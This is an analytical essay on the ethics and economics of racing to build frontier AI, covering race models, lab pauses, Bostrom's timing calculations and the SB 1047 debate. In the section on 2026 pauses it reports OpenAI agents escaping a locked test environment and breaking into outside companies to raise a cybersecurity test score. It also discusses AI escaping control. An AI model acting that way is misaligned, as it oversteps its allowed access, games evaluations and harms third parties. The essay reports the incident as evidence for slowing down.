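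That defence doesn't cover accelerating now, when Amodei considers time most valuable. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this had started at Anthropic too.

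### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which considers people who defend taking a job such as developing chemical weapons on the ground that someone else would otherwise do it. He found the defence shabby but surprisingly hard to refute, at least for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Much of the paper is about cases where people claim their acts make no difference but are wrong.

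Glover's best-known example involves a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by what they did, the bandits each take a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that someone who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm must count it as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. For an AI company, this means that bringing a dangerous capability forward by a few weeks isn't harmless merely because a few weeks seem trivial.

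Glover's principle doesn't help where an act changes nothing at all. Derek Parfit, who adapted the bandits in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), addressed that case with an example in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own.

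If four labs each say that the other three would build dangerous AI without them, all four may be right, and together they may still be responsible for the result. But it doesn't follow that any one of them should close, because a lab that leaves while the others continue may achieve nothing, or make things worse if it was the most careful. Parfit's reasoning instead supports an effort to get all four to change course together.

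Anthropic claims to be better than whoever would take its place. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with greater zeal. The consequences favour taking the job. Williams thought that counting only consequences left out George's integrity, the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves rather than what they fail to prevent. Someone who shares that view could refuse to build frontier AI even after conceding that refusing would raise the risk. Someone who cares only about outcomes would say that if George refuses, he protects his own conscience by putting other people at greater risk.

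The argument from George's case applies better to a safety researcher deciding whether to accept a job at OpenAI than to the founders of Anthropic or xAI. George would fill a post that already exists, so the choice is between him and the other man. A new lab adds a competitor with its own investors and computing power, and it doesn't replace an existing lab.

### A race in which caution costs speed

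Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

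A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When two teams know each other's skill, how safe the leader can afford to be depends on its lead. Call the lead d. The team behind can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will hold back only if:

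(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, it chooses 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the average risk is 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five. Teams also take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities.

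In the model, how safe the leader can be while staying ahead is limited by how ruthless the team following it is, however careful the leader would like to be. A careful company helps if it builds a long lead, or if it follows closely and the leader trusts it not to cut corners. It makes matters worse if it arrives just behind the leader and frightens the leader into hurrying.

The model leaves out almost everything that Amodei thinks makes Anthropic worthwhile. In it, one team's safety research can't help another, staff and customers don't reward caution, and teams can't make binding agreements. It also has a single finish line, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can change course after an accident. The model is good evidence that new entrants can raise the risk through competition alone, but it can't show whether a particular company's influence on the rest of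 the industry is large enough to offset that increase.

### Can one company hold back alone?

The events of 2026 offer some evidence of what the companies think of restraint when rivals don't join in. Until February, Anthropic explicitly promised to pause development if a model's capabilities outran the required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required.

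Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing model predicts this behaviour, since a leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead.

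Anthropic's reasoning follows from the argument for building anyway, but it weakens another part of that argument. A company can hardly set a norm of stopping when safeguards fall behind if it drops the norm once competition becomes intense. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

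In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both stop.

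A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. OpenAI endorsed the aim and said the world might need to slow the rate of progress "at some point in the future".

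*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already described how such a mechanism might work. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work. The other developers are told and pause related work too, and nobody resumes until adequate precautions are in place. No such arrangement existed in July. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

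Two companies slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks in August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

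### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei asked for an industry-wide slowdown, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three measures: embedded evaluators at each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress within democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. One company could not carry out the other two measures alone, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he thought governments might have to grant limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors could cooperate on safety.

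Altman agreed within hours that frontier AI development needed pacing, and said two days later that slowing down did not mean stopping. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that President Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China. The article also describes two earlier tests of self-restraint. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar did much to keep work on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of what they knew about its risks. In the years before the Boeing 737 Max disaster of 2018, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. The labs' position is more like Boeing's, because they are in a commercial race.

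In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. So companies can hold back alone for weeks or months, even though Anthropic warned in February of the dangers of pausing alone. None of them has held back long enough to gain the year or two that Amodei wants.

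### The proposals of November

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, alongside a further delay. Anthropic postponed the start of its next flagship model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller experiments continued, which Amodei admitted would make up part of the delay. He would extend the delay if the security work was unfinished in January.

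*Same Song, New Ticker* doubted that the delay meant much. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they have only Anthropic's word for both. It accepted that some delay had probably occurred, because the company had mentioned it in an October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei's evaluators are meant to solve this kind of problem, and Anthropic has started working with them, but the public and rival companies still can't check the dates.

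Amodei also wanted Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thought 85 was closer, and in his view the only safe course was to stop the car.

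Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then total 84 days, and the waits under the law Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, because other research could continue during each wait. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary waits fall far short of that, but the law might just provide roughly enough time.

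On the same day, OpenAI published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, but they also considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

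Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies block the training or release of a model, whereas OpenAI proposes standards shared among the labs. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. Without a common measure, a company that slowed down might be unable to tell whether its rivals had done the same.

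*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, notes that no legislature had turned either plan into law by early December. It adds that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

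## Accepting a high risk for the sake of the benefits

Some people think AI could well kill everyone but would still build it, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. This argument would apply even to a developer with no rivals, unlike the claim that somebody else will build AI regardless.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has made the most detailed argument for accepting a high risk for the sake of the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks a superintelligent system that worked as intended could cure diseases and restore old people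 to youthful health.

The paper takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective would also count everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom left that for future work. He also set aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status.

### The break-even calculation

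Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, people would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives, so they would live another 1,400 years on average.

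If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a 97% risk, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would give up. The result depends heavily on how much life AI adds. If AI raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

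The 97% figure means only that, under these assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. The model leaves out who gains and who loses, how people feel about risking their lives, and the option of waiting. When a reader described 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that the model isn't meant to show that, and that saying so could be highly misleading.

### How long to wait

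Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Rearranging his formula for the best waiting time shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
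- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%, whatever it was at the start. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 15 years if it starts at 95%.

The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last two columns add a *discount rate* of 3%, which means people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it.

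| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Without discounting, waits are longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

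Discounting reduces the value of the extra 1,360 years, because most of them are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. That holds for most of the table, but the best delay is decades long for someone who discounts the future and expects little from safety research.

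A better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, justifies accepting more risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and people discount at 3%, making life twice as good raises the risk at which they should launch from 15% to 25%. However good life became, they should never launch at a risk above 34%, because beyond some point all that matters is living to see the improvement, and a reckless launch can prevent that just as a long delay can. Making life twice as good also reverses the effect of discounting. A person who discounts should then launch earlier than one who doesn't, because she is impatient for the improvement.

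People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this with a mild curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate in health economics (at zero, every extra year counts equally). This lowers the break-even risk for the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years only to about 93%.

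### Fast development, then a pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before anyone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to finish the system and then hold it back for a few months to a few years. In many, it is also worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner.

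Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But the plan assumes the burst of safety progress will happen, and it also requires developers to keep a finished system contained while they study it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July were presumably much weaker than the system Bostrom has in mind. If keeping a finished system is dangerous, building one quickly is less attractive.

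In a later version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and run safety tests to find out. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

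Medical progress could justify delaying AGI for much longer. Bostrom calculates that if people knew age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years even without AGI, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. Someone who wants to slow AI down therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing.

This argument is compatible with supporting regulation. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, push development into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, although he notes that any lead is now only a few months. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Someone could accept his whole analysis and still have backed SB 1047, which would not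 have banned training powerful models.

### What a social planner would tolerate

Economists have asked a similar question about humanity as a whole, and some of their answers are far more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)*, the source of the 0.28% limit mentioned earlier, compares two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the running of the economy and consumption grows much faster, perhaps by 30% a year, unless the AI has the wrong goals and immediately kills everyone. A planner who cares about human welfare should be indifferent between them when the risk of extinction equals:

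1 − (welfare without the takeover ÷ welfare with a well-behaved AI)

This has the same form as Bostrom's break-even calculation, but uses welfare instead of years of life. The answer depends on θ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The next table shows the highest tolerable risk when AI raises growth to 30%.

| θ | 1% discounting | 3% discounting | 5% discounting |
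|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

With a 3% discount rate, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of about 160. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling however wealthy people become, so those already close to it would risk nearly everything for almost no gain. When θ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and enough growth can justify an enormous gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* favours values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them.

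The 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and its results can be reproduced only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At 50 times the minimum, which seems more realistic for a rich country, the same formula with θ at 1.5 gives a tolerable risk of about 9%, which is far above the published 0.28% but still far below 97%.

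Two differences explain most of the remaining gap. Bostrom considers people who will die within decades unless AI saves them, whereas the planner considers a humanity that would otherwise survive indefinitely. The people Bostrom considers could also gain centuries of life, while the only benefit in the planner's case is more consumption.

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones studied a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also reduces deaths. People who gain little from extra consumption may still strongly want to live longer, so much of the disagreement about tolerable risk may be about whether AI will extend lives or only increase wealth.

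Even the cautious planner gives little weight to the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that, with θ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At that discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for about 0.3% as much as welfare today.

### Future generations

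The most obvious objection to Bostrom's argument is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Other people survive when a patient dies in surgery, but a failed AI launch might kill everyone.

Counting future people greatly reduces the harm of delay, because the goal becomes the survival of humanity rather than of each person now alive. Suppose the chance of humanity dying out from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, a successful launch would almost eliminate that risk, and safety work cuts AI risk by 10% a year. Replacing the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's formula with 0.1% lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to just under 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, people should then wait about 38 years instead of nine.

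The impersonal view still allows some gambles. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other threats humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks, and worried that better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

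In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism, now considered only people alive today. He thought this restriction would let Bostrom push an accelerationist conclusion and, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethics and so is worth studying separately. He pointed out that several of his earlier papers had likewise studied the impersonal view on its own.

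His defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, and the title does specify "existing people". But Häggström worries about what happens when policymakers read the paper. The surgery comparison doesn't hold without the restriction to existing people, and the comparison is much easier to remember than the restriction.

### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objected that most people want more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. He cites no survey. Some people may think they would gain little from living far beyond seventy, and Bostrom accepts that this view would favour much longer delays. He attributes the view mainly to the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. In a study he cites of hospital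 patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Häggström notes that in some of the models in Bostrom's paper, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this is true only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so waiting would achieve almost nothing. That conclusion is less reckless than it sounds, but it doesn't settle who may take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he found it shockingly elitist that Bostrom didn't discuss consent.

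A supporter of launching could reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so other things being equal they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should also favour launching sooner. These differences are a good reason not to let healthy people in rich countries decide alone, but they don't justify leaving the decision to a company, because the sick and the old could express their own preferences in a vote.

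One reader of the paper tested the argument with a deal most people would find horrifying, in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die, so the simple model treats this deal the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse, since the 3% who survive the deal could rebuild.

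Bostrom answered that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also thought that killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equivalent. He added that the reader's deal would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. The reader replied that the same comparison also counts against the later models, though with smaller percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model recommends launching at a 32% risk, which is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity to give everyone else longer lives.

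The distinction between killing people and letting them die might help justify a government's decision not to ban AI. It does much less to justify a company's decision to launch, because the company would be carrying out the launch itself. The two deals do differ in inequality, but that difference favours the gamble only for people who would prefer everyone dying to a few surviving.

### Who makes this argument in public

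Bostrom explores the argument without adopting it as his overall view. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that the threat of extinction puts AI in a different moral category from housing policy, medicine or even war. Rejecting that claim removes a major objection to accelerating AI development, but it doesn't establish that any particular risk is worth taking. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought Bostrom's abstract to a wider audience by quoting it in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which doesn't imply that the blog endorsed it.

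The builders' own positions differ from the argument in Bostrom's paper. Häggström fears that Amodei will find the paper persuasive, but doesn't claim that Amodei has used its argument. Amodei expects great benefits from AI, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines it compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. But he defends Anthropic on the grounds that it lowers the risk, not that longer lives justify a high one. Altman publicly rejects even a 6% chance of extinction, a position nearly opposite to that of Bostrom's simple model.

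## What AI companies said for and against SB 1047

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had warned about AI for years, each sent a letter about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, six days after Wiener amended it. Both companies took catastrophic misuse of AI seriously and wanted some level of government to regulate frontier models. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Anthropic thought it would probably do more good than harm.

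No major AI company had backed the bill outright by the middle of that month. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Google and Meta had come out against it, and that Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

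In its letter to Wiener, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of having companies develop and deploy frontier models safely, but objected to a state doing the regulating. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Kwon thought should be left to federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. He argued that if states competed with these bodies for scarce specialists, the country would be less well protected.

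Kwon's argument is about *institutional competence*, the ability of a government body to write, apply and revise rules so that they achieve their aim. In the decision model, he gives California a lower q than Washington, and he thinks California's efforts would lower Washington's q too. Someone with a high risk estimate could make the same argument.

Kwon also argued on economic grounds that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He cited Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state. But the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so leaving would not have freed a company from it. A company might have avoided the bill by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have lost customers in what Lovely describes as the world's fifth-largest economy.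 Kwon did not estimate how many companies would leave or withhold their models.

As evidence that federal work was under way, Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would have widened access to resources for AI research, and the third was about AI education. None of the bills, as Kwon described them, would have placed a safety duty on developers. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the executive order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

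Wiener replied that he too would ideally leave the matter to Congress, but that Congress had not acted. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he also complained that OpenAI hadn't criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to the Attorney General's powers and the new Board of Frontier Models, though only because they belonged to a state.

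### What Anthropic wanted changed

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter headed "Support if Amended" that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support it if lawmakers made every change it requested, and said it might or might not if they made only some.

Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. The July version would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that an agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong ones. Its own leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

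Anthropic proposed that any company training a model for more than $100 million should have to publish a safety plan. The state could act against a company that failed to follow its plan or lied about it, but would not decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic responded to people who think developers should never be liable for what criminals do. It agreed that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer should not be liable, since it could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help with one. Anthropic therefore argued that developers have a duty to investigate how people could misuse their models and to take reasonable precautions.

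Anthropic also thought this approach should appeal to honest sceptics, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible can skip the precautions and expect never to pay. People with very different risk estimates could therefore support the same law.

Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. Liability gives even less protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Someone with a high p(doom) therefore has a particular reason to want rules that apply before any harm occurs.

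The next table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Request in July 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly: penalties narrowed, but the state could seek an injunction over any violation |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of a company's plan in deciding whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
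| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No: 72 hours |
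| Remove whistleblower protection for contractors | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

The final bill was in one respect more lenient than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state penalise a company that lied about its safety plan even if no harm had yet occurred, but under the final text the main penalty applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

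Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. In a letter to Governor Newsom signed by Amodei, the company said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but that it was not certain. It most valued the requirement that companies be honest, because nothing then prevented them from making misleading statements about their safety tests. It also expected the bill to give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing AI risk.

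Amodei still worried that pre-harm enforcement could return indirectly. The Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for the auditors who would judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. He thought these burdens would be manageable if the state showed restraint. Anthropic also doubted the state's competence, but not enough to reverse its judgment of the bill.

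The letter stopped short of endorsing the final bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose it. This was consistent with the company's July promise, which applied only if lawmakers accepted every amendment, but it meant Newsom could veto the bill without overruling any leading developer that had formally endorsed it.

### Would Congress act in time?

Anthropic accepted OpenAI's main premise, writing that the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle national security risks, but it feared that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time". It thought serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years. In response to the worry about scarce expertise, it said California could use the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was likely to develop with the companies.

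So the two companies disagreed mainly about Congress rather than about how dangerous AI was. But confidence in Congress doesn't by itself justify opposing a state law. Suppose a federal law would remove 10% of the risk, a state law would remove 5%, and the federal law would replace the state one. Leaving costs aside, someone who gives Congress an 80% chance of acting in time expects waiting to remove 8% of the risk on average. If the state law lowered that chance to 70%, passing it would still remove 8.5% on average (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5%). Passing the state law would remove less risk than waiting only if it pushed the chance of federal action below 60%.

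Someone who thinks Congress has only a 20% chance of passing a federal law expects waiting for one to remove 2% of the risk. The state law would remove 5%, so that person should prefer it even if it made a federal law impossible.

OpenAI therefore needed to show that a California law would obstruct a federal one or cost too much. Kwon tried to do this by pointing to competition for specialists, but he did not indicate how many California would need. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, pointed out that Congress could override a state law later. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) also quoted Anthropic's doubts about Congress with approval.

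Anthropic's forecast has held up well. In September 2026, more than two years after the two letters, OpenAI was still calling for mandatory national rules.

### Two tests of OpenAI's reason

Supporters of SB 1047 asked whether OpenAI would back the same text as a federal law, with federal agencies in place of California's. The answer would show whether OpenAI objected only to the level of government or had other objections it had not explained. Kwon's letter leaves the question open, because he supported the intent behind "some" of the bill's provisions without specifying which ones Congress should adopt.

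The other test was OpenAI's support for AB 3211, a California bill that would have required tech companies to label AI-generated content. Tong (2024) reported this support on 26 August in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, five days after OpenAI warned against a patchwork of state laws. Kwon wrote to the bill's author that labels could help people understand where online content came from, and that this was especially important in an election year. Critics asked why California should regulate AI through AB 3211 but not SB 1047. A company that sells the same products nationwide might well have to follow California's labelling rules everywhere.

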